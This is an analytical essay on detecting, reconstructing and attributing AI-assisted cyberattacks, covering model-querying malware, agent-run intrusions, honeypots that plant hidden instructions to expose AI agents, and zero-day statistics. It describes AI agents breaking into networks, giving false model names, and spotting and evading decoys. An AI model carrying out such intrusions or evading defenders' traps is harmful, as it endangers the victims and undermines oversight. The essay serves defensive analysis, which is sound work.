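Rewritten code can get past security software that relies on signatures. In June 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group found PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program designed to ask Google's Gemini model for new versions of its own code. One variant was supposed to request a complete rewrite every hour. On 500 infected machines, it could have produced 84,000 versions in a week (500 × 24 × 7), and a signature for one version might not have matched any of the others.

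Those versions would still have had a lot in common. Each needed a Gemini access key, the same payload and the instructions for the next rewrite, or the process would have stopped. Each would also have contacted Gemini every hour. Network monitoring can detect this regular pattern, although it stands out less now that so much ordinary software uses AI services.

PROMPTFLUX was never a real test of the idea, because its developers had switched off the rewriting function in the version Google examined. Google also saw no sign that the program could break into a network. The program is better evidence that some attackers want self-rewriting malware than that such malware works.

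Code that a model has written to look harmless can also attract attention. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described two families of malware, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, used in Russian-linked attacks on Ukrainian organisations. Both contained a lot of code that did nothing useful. LONGSTREAM checked the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times, and CANFAIL contained comments, apparently written by the model, that marked parts of the program as unused. A human analyst would probably find such oddities suspicious, though an automatic scanner might miss them.

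Defenders who watch behaviour can recognise an attack even if they haven't seen its code before. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) reports that agents in real attacks have left "distinct operational traces". Dekel and Fakterman work for Unit 42, which tracked more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026, according to *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026). The victims included government bodies, manufacturers and schools. In each campaign, a person provided the first access and set the goals, and an agent then did most of the work.

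The most obvious trace was speed. The median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds while a person was in control and 1.4 seconds after an agent took over. Nobody types that fast for long, so a short gap can rule out a person at the keyboard, but it can't distinguish an AI agent from a conventional attack script. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) recorded attacks on decoy systems called honeypots. Most of the automated visitors responded within 1.7 seconds, about as fast as the researchers' own AI agents.

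How an intruder reacts to failure is more informative. In one of Unit 42's campaigns, an agent that could not get higher permissions tried five different approaches in a row. A script usually repeats the same attempt or stops, and a person needs time to think before changing approach. An intruder that changes approach within seconds is probably an agent, or at least a person with a lot of automated help.

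One agent issued about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity, spread over two days. It averaged one every 10.5 seconds, but the median gap was 1.4 seconds, so agents probably work in bursts with pauses in between. Defenders may therefore learn more from short bursts of commands than from the daily total.

Google came to a similar view of the tools it examined. Its analysts think such tools trade stealth for speed and leave noisy traces, Otto reports. This can suit an attacker whose victims have nobody on duty to respond to an alarm.

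There is little evidence that AI-run attacks are inherently invisible, although a noisy attack can still go undetected. One of Unit 42's campaigns lasted 12 days and involved more than 8,000 commands.

### Whether investigators can reconstruct the attack

The agents in Unit 42's campaigns also left evidence of their reasoning. Faisal writes that in every campaign they organised their commands under headings and described them in unusual detail, and that in more than half they left visible notes on what they were doing and why. Investigators normally have to infer an intruder's intentions from the files the intruder opened, but a note that the operator had asked for payment records, for instance, would show both the goal and that a person had set it.

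Claude gave GTG-1002's operators passwords that did not work. An agent's notes on a victim's machine could contain the same sort of error, so investigators should check them against other records.

Conventional malware contains its commands, so an analyst with a copy can usually work out what it does. Malware that gets its commands from a model while running may contain only the prompt, and the commands can vary from one machine to the next.

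The requests that malware sends to a model can still reveal what the attackers want. In 2025, APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used a program called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The program used Hugging Face to ask an open-weight model for commands that would collect documents and details of the victim's computer. Google Threat Intelligence Group could tell the attackers' aims from the wording of these requests. The requests also went through an outside company, which may have had a record of them and of the model's answers even if the victim had neither.

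PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware that Google saw calling a model in a live operation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* later said that malware that requests new code while it runs is experimental. The two accounts are compatible if the report meant programs that rewrite themselves, as PROMPTFLUX was supposed to do. PROMPTSTEAL's task was simpler, because it only needed a few commands from the model and ran whatever came back.

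Google's November 2025 overview included four programs that depended on a model:

| Program | What it used a model for | Stage of use in November 2025 | Who might hold a record of the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewriting its own code | Experimental | Google, which runs Gemini |
| PROMPTLOCK | Writing scripts to copy and encrypt files | Experimental | Whoever ran the model |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writing commands to collect documents and system details | Live operations | Hugging Face |
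| QUIETVAULT | Searching an infected machine for more passwords and keys | Live operations | The victim, and the supplier of the victim's AI tools |

QUIETVAULT used AI tools already on the victim's machine, so any record the tools' supplier kept would appear under the victim's account. PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen access keys, which would have pointed to their rightful owners.

Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX, and later those behind PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sent Gemini a description of the screen and received instructions on where to tap. PROMPTSPY's operators could replace its access key remotely, so suspending a single account might have stopped it only briefly.

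Attackers who ask an AI model for help can reveal themselves to its provider, even if their malware never contacts a model. An Iranian state group that Google calls TEMP.Zagros asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt the group's campaign.

Automation therefore seems to make attacks easier to reconstruct on the whole, at least for now. An agent that annotates its commands leaves more explanation than most human intruders, and using a hosted model creates records outside the victim's network. The main exception is an attack that nobody discovers until the records are gone, which was already a problem before AI.

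### Whether a model wrote the code

Investigators sometimes must judge from a program alone whether AI wrote it. The best-known case is a zero-day exploit that Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026, the first that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check that follows a password, in a popular open-source tool for administering computers over the web, but the attacker still needed a valid password. Prominent criminals were planning together to use it against many victims at once. Google warned the vendor and may have stopped the attack before it began.

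Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped both to discover the flaw and to write the exploit. Its evidence about the writing came from the code, which had textbook formatting, many tutorial-style explanations, and a severity score that Google considered a model's invention. The flaw was still secret, so it had no official score, and criminals have little reason to grade a tool they intend to use themselves. A model trained on published vulnerability reports could easily add a score because such reports usually include one.

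The evidence that AI discovered the flaw is weaker. Google points out that the flaw was a logic error in which a developer had written an exception that undermined the extra check. Traditional scanning tools mostly look for crashes and badly handled input and often miss such contradictions, while the leading models are getting better at spotting them. But people find logic flaws too. A criminal could have found this one by reading the source code and then asked a model to write the exploit, and the result might have looked the same.

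Google did not believe that the attacker had used Gemini, and it named no other model. It could presumably check its own records of Gemini use but not its competitors' records. The code's style would not have shown which model was used, because many models were trained on the same public code and produce similar code.

The style did not identify the criminals either. Google had seen them planning the operation and connected the exploit with them through that campaign.

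Google gave no error rate for this kind of judgement, so outsiders can't tell how often "high confidence" turns out to be wrong. Error rates matter a great deal here, and so does the share of code that AI really wrote. Imagine a method that recognises 90% of AI-written programs and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. An analyst applies it to 1,000 malicious programs:

| AI-written programs among the 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged programs that people wrote |
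|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 73% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 5% |

The method is equally good in all three rows, but a positive result means much more when AI-written malware is common. A fair test would therefore need programs whose authorship is known, in a mix similar to what analysts receive. Good results on students' exercises might not carry over to exploits, which are often short and written by people who copy freely from one another.

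Many programs also have more than one author. A model may draft a program that a person then rewrites, or a person may write one and have a model tidy it up. Neither "AI-written" nor "human-written" is quite accurate for these programs, and the more the second author changes, the less the first author's style can show. Clear signs of a model are therefore fairly good evidence that one took part, but their absence does little to rule that out.

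A program that looks AI-written isn't necessarily dangerous. Models write a large share of ordinary software, so a defender who blocked everything that looked AI-written would block a lot of legitimate work. Knowing whether AI wrote a program is useful mainly to people who want to know how attackers' methods are changing.

### Whether anyone can say who did it

Analysts can understand what a program does and still be wrong about where it came from. When PromptLock surfaced in August 2025, observers took it for criminal ransomware, but it was a prototype from New York University. Google Threat Intelligence Group lists it as a proof of concept that could explore an infected machine, copy files and encrypt them, using scripts that a model wrote during the attack. Observers described its abilities correctly, but they couldn't tell from the code that academics had written it with no victim in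 mind.

Investigators might hope to link attacks by identifying the model the attacker used. Pasquini and colleagues developed a classifier that distinguished 15 models with about 90% accuracy. They built honeypots that offered fake credentials to AI agents. To get the credentials, an agent usually had to name the model it ran on and write short texts, such as a reason for needing access. The researchers then compared the names and texts with earlier runs of known models.

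Most of that accuracy came from the names. They were enough to identify the model in 89% of the runs, after the researchers discounted names that agents often give falsely. About a third of the runs contained at least one false name, usually that of a retired model. The agents gave these names without being told to lie, so a stated name is useful evidence only when the analyst knows which false names to expect.

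The writing alone was a much weaker clue, identifying the right model in 45% of runs on one decoy and 54% on another. Random guessing among 15 models would be right about 7% of the time, so models do write in recognisably different ways, but an investigator who relied on style would be wrong about half the time. With three guesses allowed, the figures rose to 67% and 78%. Results also varied by model, from 81% for Grok-4.6 to 21% for GLM-5.3.

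When the researchers told six of the models to give a false name, the names became unreliable, and most of the remaining evidence was in the style. Defenders can therefore expect to do much better against careless attackers than against those who try to avoid attribution.

The combined method remained about as accurate when the agents had a kind of task, or ran on agent software, that the researchers had left out of its training data. The researchers also identified the agent software in 92% of runs, from traits such as how it handled delays. But they had only four kinds of software to choose from, and they had launched the agents themselves. Real attackers may use models and software that no one has catalogued.

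Even correctly identifying an attacker's model and agent software reveals little about who the attacker is. If every combination of 15 models and four kinds of agent software were equally popular, two unrelated attackers would use the same pair about once in 60 cases. In practice, people favour a few popular tools. If 40% of attackers used the same pair, two unrelated attackers would both be using it 16% of the time (0.4²), and a match would be very weak evidence that they were connected.

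Agents may also remove some clues that investigators used to rely on. According to Faisal, Unit 42 found no stable pattern that would tie an attack to a particular group, because an agent writes new programs for each attack. This finding supports the premise that AI-written code shows no personal style, but it concerns only the code.

Attackers sometimes say that they used AI. In September 2026 Unit 42 investigated an extortion case in which an intruder used more than 50 known techniques in less than ten hours, work that would normally take human operators about two weeks. During the negotiations, the attacker said they had used leading AI models and software built for attacks. The pace makes this claim believable, but an extortionist also benefits from sounding formidable. The statement gave no clue to the attacker's identity.

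Of the three meanings of "without traces", this one comes closest to being true. Investigators can often tell that AI was used, and sometimes which model, but they still depend on payments, servers, accounts and human mistakes to identify the attacker.

### Counting AI agents with decoys

The evidence so far comes from attacks that somebody noticed. Honeypots can partly avoid this limitation because nobody has a legitimate reason to use one. Every visitor is therefore suspicious, and a quiet attacker can't hide among ordinary staff activity.

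Reworr and Volkov put decoy servers on ten internet addresses in various countries for about three months, ending in January 2025. The servers contained hidden questions and instructions for AI models. Ordinary attack programs would ignore these, but an agent might follow them and reveal itself. A person might also respond, so the researchers used reply speed to tell people from agents. They recorded 8,130,731 interactions and found eight potential AI agents.

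That is about one in a million, but it is not the share of attackers who used AI, because a simple program may try thousands of passwords in a row and each try adds to the total. Some of the eight may not have been agents. One took more than ten seconds between many of its commands, and the researchers thought it was more likely a person.

The count could also have been too low. The decoys offered only one kind of remote login, and the researchers acknowledge that attackers with more valuable targets may never have come across them. People who used AI to write their tools but ran them in the ordinary way would have looked like other attackers, as would an agent that ignored the hidden instructions.

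This last problem has grown since. Pasquini and colleagues found hidden instructions unreliable against newer models such as Claude Opus 5. These models may also take the instructions as a sign that the server is a trap. Suppose that half of all agents responded to the instructions in 2024 and only one in twenty does now. The number of agents could then have grown tenfold without changing the count.

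*Honeyval* (2026) tested AI agents against web honeypots and found that they recognised simple, rule-based ones in the great majority of cases. Honeypots that used a language model to generate responses fooled most of the agents and kept them busy about 2.6 times as long. An agent that recognises a honeypot and leaves early gives the defender much less evidence, so counts from simple honeypots probably miss the more capable agents.

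The eight potential agents therefore show how rare obvious AI agents were on one kind of decoy in late 2024. They don't show how common agents are now, after the campaigns that Unit 42, Google and the Japanese investigators described. A current estimate would require realistic decoys of several kinds, a detection method that doesn't depend on agents obeying hidden text, and a separate test of how many known agents that method misses.

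### The attacks nobody recognised

All of these findings may be biased, because investigators can describe only the attacks they know about, and they are less likely to know about attacks that left few traces. The known AI-run attacks may be noisy because AI agents are noisy, or because nobody noticed the quieter attacks.

A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose there are 100 AI-run attacks, 70 noisy and 30 quiet, and investigators recognise half of the noisy ones but only one in 50 of the quiet ones. They would know of 35 noisy attacks and probably at most one quiet one. Nearly every case on record would be noisy, although 30% of the attacks were quiet.

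The objection applies especially to Unit 42's finding that agents left headings and descriptions in every campaign. If the researchers recognised the agents partly by those features, they might have missed campaigns without them. The finding is still useful for recognising similar agents, but it doesn't show that all agents leave headings and descriptions.

A victim may also notice a break-in and reconstruct most of it without realising that an agent was involved, so the case is recorded as an ordinary intrusion. If the agent worked slowly, used common tools and left no notes, there may be nothing on the victim's machines to distinguish it from a human attacker.

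In at least one known case, Services Australia did not notice the OpenAI agent in its Medicare statistics portal, although nobody had designed the agent for stealth.

Still, the objection leaves the number of hidden attacks uncertain, since it is as consistent with five as with five thousand. StealthBench found that agents also often gave themselves away in controlled tests, which don't depend on a victim noticing anything, although those agents had not been told to be discreet. The tests suggest that some of the noise in the known cases is real and not just a result of how investigators found them.

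There is also a bias in the other direction, because AI-run attacks get far more publicity than ordinary ones. In an interview published by Unit 42, its head of threat intelligence, Andy Piazza, said such campaigns seemed more prominent in media coverage than among actual threats. He thought demand for stories about AI was partly responsible.

Piazza also discussed a campaign that investigators could study closely because the agent had exposed its own files. He told IT Brew that the attackers "weren't very successful" overall and got only some basic data. That may mean autonomous attacks are still clumsy, or only that the operators who expose their files are clumsy.

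The best way to estimate how many attacks are missing is to start from a record that doesn't come from the victims. An AI company that finds 50 intrusions in its own logs could ask each victim whether it had already noticed the intrusion and, if so, whether it had linked it to AI. If 20 had noticed and five of those had linked it to AI, 60% of these attacks would have gone unnoticed and 10% would have entered the victims' records as AI-run. Attackers' exposed servers could provide similar lists. Such a survey would still leave out attackers who use private models and keep their servers closed, but it would replace guesses about how many attacks are missed with a measured rate for a known group.

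## What counts of exploited flaws can and cannot show

The cases so far show that attackers use AI, but not how much it has changed the total number of attacks. Researchers usually study this by counting the vulnerabilities that attackers exploit and measuring how soon exploitation begins. Google's count rose sharply in 2026, while another research group found a much smaller increase. AI is one of several possible explanations for the rise in Google's count.

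### Google's count of zero-days

Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from an average of 11 a month earlier in the year and eight a month in 2025. Google's annual totals had been fairly stable, at 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026). A full year at August's rate would total 264.

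A single high month can be a fluke. If zero-days turn up independently and the true average is 11 a month, a month with 22 or more should happen about once in 440 months. But attackers often need several flaws to reach one goal, and Charrier and colleagues say that combinations of three or more inflated the 2025 count for mobile phones. If flaws always came in threes, August would have had about seven combinations instead of the usual four, and a month that high would happen by chance about once in 13 months.

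The count also gives every flaw the same weight. The two PaperCut flaws would add two to the August total, even though a single operator later used them against at least 395 organisations. The exploit_agent framework works from published patches, so its attacks would add nothing to a count of zero-days, no matter how many websites it broke into.

Google's wider count includes flaws that attackers exploited only after a patch was released. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports 141 exploited flaws for January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Subtracting the zero-days leaves about three already patched flaws a month in 2025 and nearly seven a month in 2026. Google's researchers think these already patched flaws account for most of the growth.

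### How soon exploitation begins

If AI helps attackers turn patches into exploits, the time between patch and exploit should shrink. Most trackers, however, start counting on the day a flaw appears in the CVE list, the public register that gives each known flaw a number. That is often, but not always, the day of the patch.

The end point varies more. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, uses the date exploitation was confirmed, drawing on the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), from the exploit-tracking company VulnCheck, uses the earliest evidence of exploitation from any source. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) uses the first attack seen by the company's own software on ordinary working servers. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability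 exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports a figure published by the security company Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026.

| Source | Flaws included | Time from publication to exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Heaton, from CISA's catalogue | 1,656, of all ages | Median of 272 days; 13% on or before the day of publication |
| VulnCheck | 495 with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026 | 23% on or before the day of publication; 39% within a month |
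| CrowdSec | 332 that attackers can reach over the internet, late 2024 to mid-2026 | 36% within a day; 63% within a week |
| Pogorelec, from Rapid7 | Those Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026 | 71% within a week |

The median of nine months and the figure of 71% within a week can both be right. CISA started its catalogue in November 2021 and added many old flaws, so a flaw from 2017 may show a gap of four years even if attackers exploited it immediately. CrowdSec's sample has the opposite bias because it covers less than two years and leaves out software that attackers can't reach from the internet.

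Trends within one source are more informative, but they are also mixed. The median in VulnCheck's data fell from 120 days to 80, according to Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. This was mainly because fewer of the newly exploited flaws were more than a year old. The share that attackers exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29% in 2025 to 23%, and the share exploited within a month barely moved (38% and 39%). So VulnCheck's figures give little support to the idea that AI made the fastest attackers faster in the first half of 2026.

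### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Two PHP flaws, which the press called PHP2Shell, show how much a count depends on what people include. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that one had been known since a 2024 audit but PHP's developers could not agree on a fix, and that both drew serious attention only after AI companies reviewed the code in August 2026. The patches came out on 21 October.

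Within days there were hundreds of supposed exploits. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to use them, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded. The public exploits mostly failed because a standard protection makes the layout of a program's memory unpredictable. A VulnCheck researcher said in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* (Greig, 2026) that they worked only in laboratory conditions. In the same article, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins pointed out that some companies used "exploitation" for targeted attacks by skilled groups and others for any attempt, including those that could not work.

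The security company Sophos retracted a report of successful exploitation, and another company, Unit 42, could no longer confirm that an attack on a European government agency had involved the PHP flaws. By 26 October, decoys and sensors run by a Dutch research group had received more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Another researcher had recorded 35 real break-ins, but only on decoys configured to make the attack easy. A report of actual victims followed two days later. Attackers had compromised 24 firewalls in four countries and breached a network linked to the US government, according to Corvin (2026) in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*.

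Whether the two PHP flaws were zero-days depends on whether attempted attacks count. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports attempts on 17 October, four days before the patch. Counting these attempts would add two zero-days to the October total, but if a successful attack is required, we would need to know whether any of them worked.

### Why published exploits are a poor measure

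Published exploits are easy to count, but AI has made the count much less useful. VulnCheck's staff check supposed exploits on GitHub and similar sites before adding them to the company's database. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that they accepted about 51% of those on GitHub in recent years but only about 45% in 2026. At those rates, the number of supposed exploits there could grow by 13% with no growth in valid ones. The most common reason for rejection was that the files contained no exploit, and often only an AI-written summary. The second was that the exploit was an AI-generated fake, which Peterson thinks people post to gain attention or improve a CV.

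Attackers also have good reasons to keep a working exploit private. Of the flaws used in ransomware attacks in 2025, about a third still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, according to VulnCheck (2026). In the PHP case, the analyst Adrian Sanabria noted that none of the public exploits seemed to work, while two security firms apparently had unreleased ones that did. A count of published exploits would have included hundreds of useless programs and omitted the few working ones.

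### Rival explanations for the rise

Attackers' own use of AI, the explanation that matters most here, fits the growth in already patched flaws better than the jump in zero-days, because a zero-day has no patch for an attacker to learn from. The timing also fits poorly. Rapid7 (2026) found that confirmed exploitation of new, serious flaws had already doubled in 2025, from 71 to 146, when models were much worse at writing exploits. To test this explanation, investigators would need to link each exploited flaw to an attacker and look for AI use in that attacker's servers or accounts. If AI were responsible, much of the growth should come from groups that had never managed such exploits before.

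Defenders' use of AI could have a similar effect. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google* (2026) reports that Google used AI to help fix 1,072 security flaws in its Chrome browser in June 2026, more than in the previous two years combined. Attackers can study every published fix. After an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, one group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure and five more within a week, Markovic reports, and none of them needed AI to benefit from the discovery.

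Records of who found each flaw, and how, would show whether this is common. So far it seems not to be. In a sample of 1,061 AI-found flaws that VulnCheck examined, attackers had exploited only 14, or 1.3%. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives a similar ratio, 1.4%, of newly exploited to newly published flaws. However, CVE entries have no standard label for AI discoveries, so any sample of them is incomplete.

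Defenders may have caught more attacks even though attackers did nothing new. The dates of first use would help to settle this. In 2025, criminals exploited a flaw in Oracle's business software from at least 9 August, weeks before the patch, and Charrier and colleagues mention suspicious activity from 10 July. Better detection is a good explanation if most of the 22 zero-days from August 2026 turn out to have been in use since spring, but not if attackers first used most of them in August.

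A single large campaign could also produce a spike, especially if the attacker combined several flaws. Sorting the 22 flaws by attacker would show whether this happened, but Otto's account of Google's figures does not include that breakdown. Counting campaigns as well as flaws would help, because a group that used five flaws in one operation would add only one campaign to the count.

Changes in counting also affect the totals. Monthly additions to the CVE list doubled between January and August 2026, from 5,045 to 10,740, but part of the longer-term growth comes from a rule change that lets more organisations issue CVE numbers, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such statistics. That change doesn't directly affect lists of exploited flaws, but new sources do. CrowdSec became one of VulnCheck's sources and expanded a lot in 2025, so some of the exploitation recorded that year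 might have gone unrecorded before.

It is unclear whether Google's average of 11 zero-days a month, from a September report with data through August, includes all 22 of August's cases. If it does, the first seven months averaged only about nine. If not, Google probably added some of the August cases later, which would be normal because researchers keep discovering old attacks. Ruling out a counting effect would require recounting both years with the same sources, definitions and time allowed for late discoveries.

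Comparing trackers is a rough substitute. Google's monthly average for all exploited flaws rose by two-thirds between 2025 and the first eight months of 2026. VulnCheck's rose by only 12% between 2025 and the first half of 2026, and its count of flaws exploited on or before publication fell from about 21 a month to 19. VulnCheck's data end in June, so they don't cover the August jump, but they make it hard to argue that a wave of AI-made zero-days was already under way in the spring.

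### Estimating the attacks nobody detected

The number of detected attacks, like the count of AI agents on decoys, can stay flat while attacks multiply if defenders detect a smaller share of them. Google's figures have the same ambiguity. Browser flaws made up less than 10% of the zero-days Google counted in 2025. Charrier and colleagues think browsers have become harder to attack, but also that attackers have become harder to observe.

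The decoys in Zero Day Clock's data have recorded attacks on only about a quarter of the flaws in catalogues of known exploitation. They have recorded attacks on 45% of the listed flaws in network devices, 2% of those in operating systems and none of those in Apple's products. Adding more decoys of the same kind doesn't fill these gaps. An AI-built exploit for a phone could be in wide use without appearing in such data.

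Investigators can use the time it took to discover past intrusions to estimate how many recent ones are still to be found. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes an Iran-linked group that kept its access to a victim for over two years and China-linked intruders who went undetected for at least 18 months. Totals published before these intrusions were discovered did not include them. Suppose half of the known intrusions from earlier years were discovered within six months of starting. If investigators have so far found 40 intrusions that began in a particular month half a year ago, they can expect to find about 40 more.

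This works only for intrusions that somebody eventually finds, and only if the delays stay similar. Spies who stay in a network for two years give defenders hundreds of days to notice them, far more than an agent that steals a database in six hours and leaves. Delays measured in espionage cases are therefore little help in estimating how long fast, automated theft will go unnoticed.

Another way to estimate the total is to compare two independent lists, as biologists do to estimate animal populations. If one security company knows of 60 attacks and another knows of 50, with 20 on both lists, the second company found a third of the first company's cases. If it also found a third of all attacks, there were about 150, of which 60 are on neither list. In practice, both companies are more likely to notice noisy attacks, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The same bias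 affects the known cases of AI-run attacks.

Researchers can also search old records once a flaw becomes public. CrowdSec found that attackers using five IP addresses had been exploiting one flaw 42 days before other researchers published it. Repeating this search for every new flaw would show how often attackers exploit flaws before publication, at least on servers whose records were kept. The most reliable method would be to pick organisations at random and examine their networks thoroughly, whether or not there had been an alarm. That would be expensive and would still miss intruders whose traces had gone, but the sample would not depend on an attacker having made a mistake.
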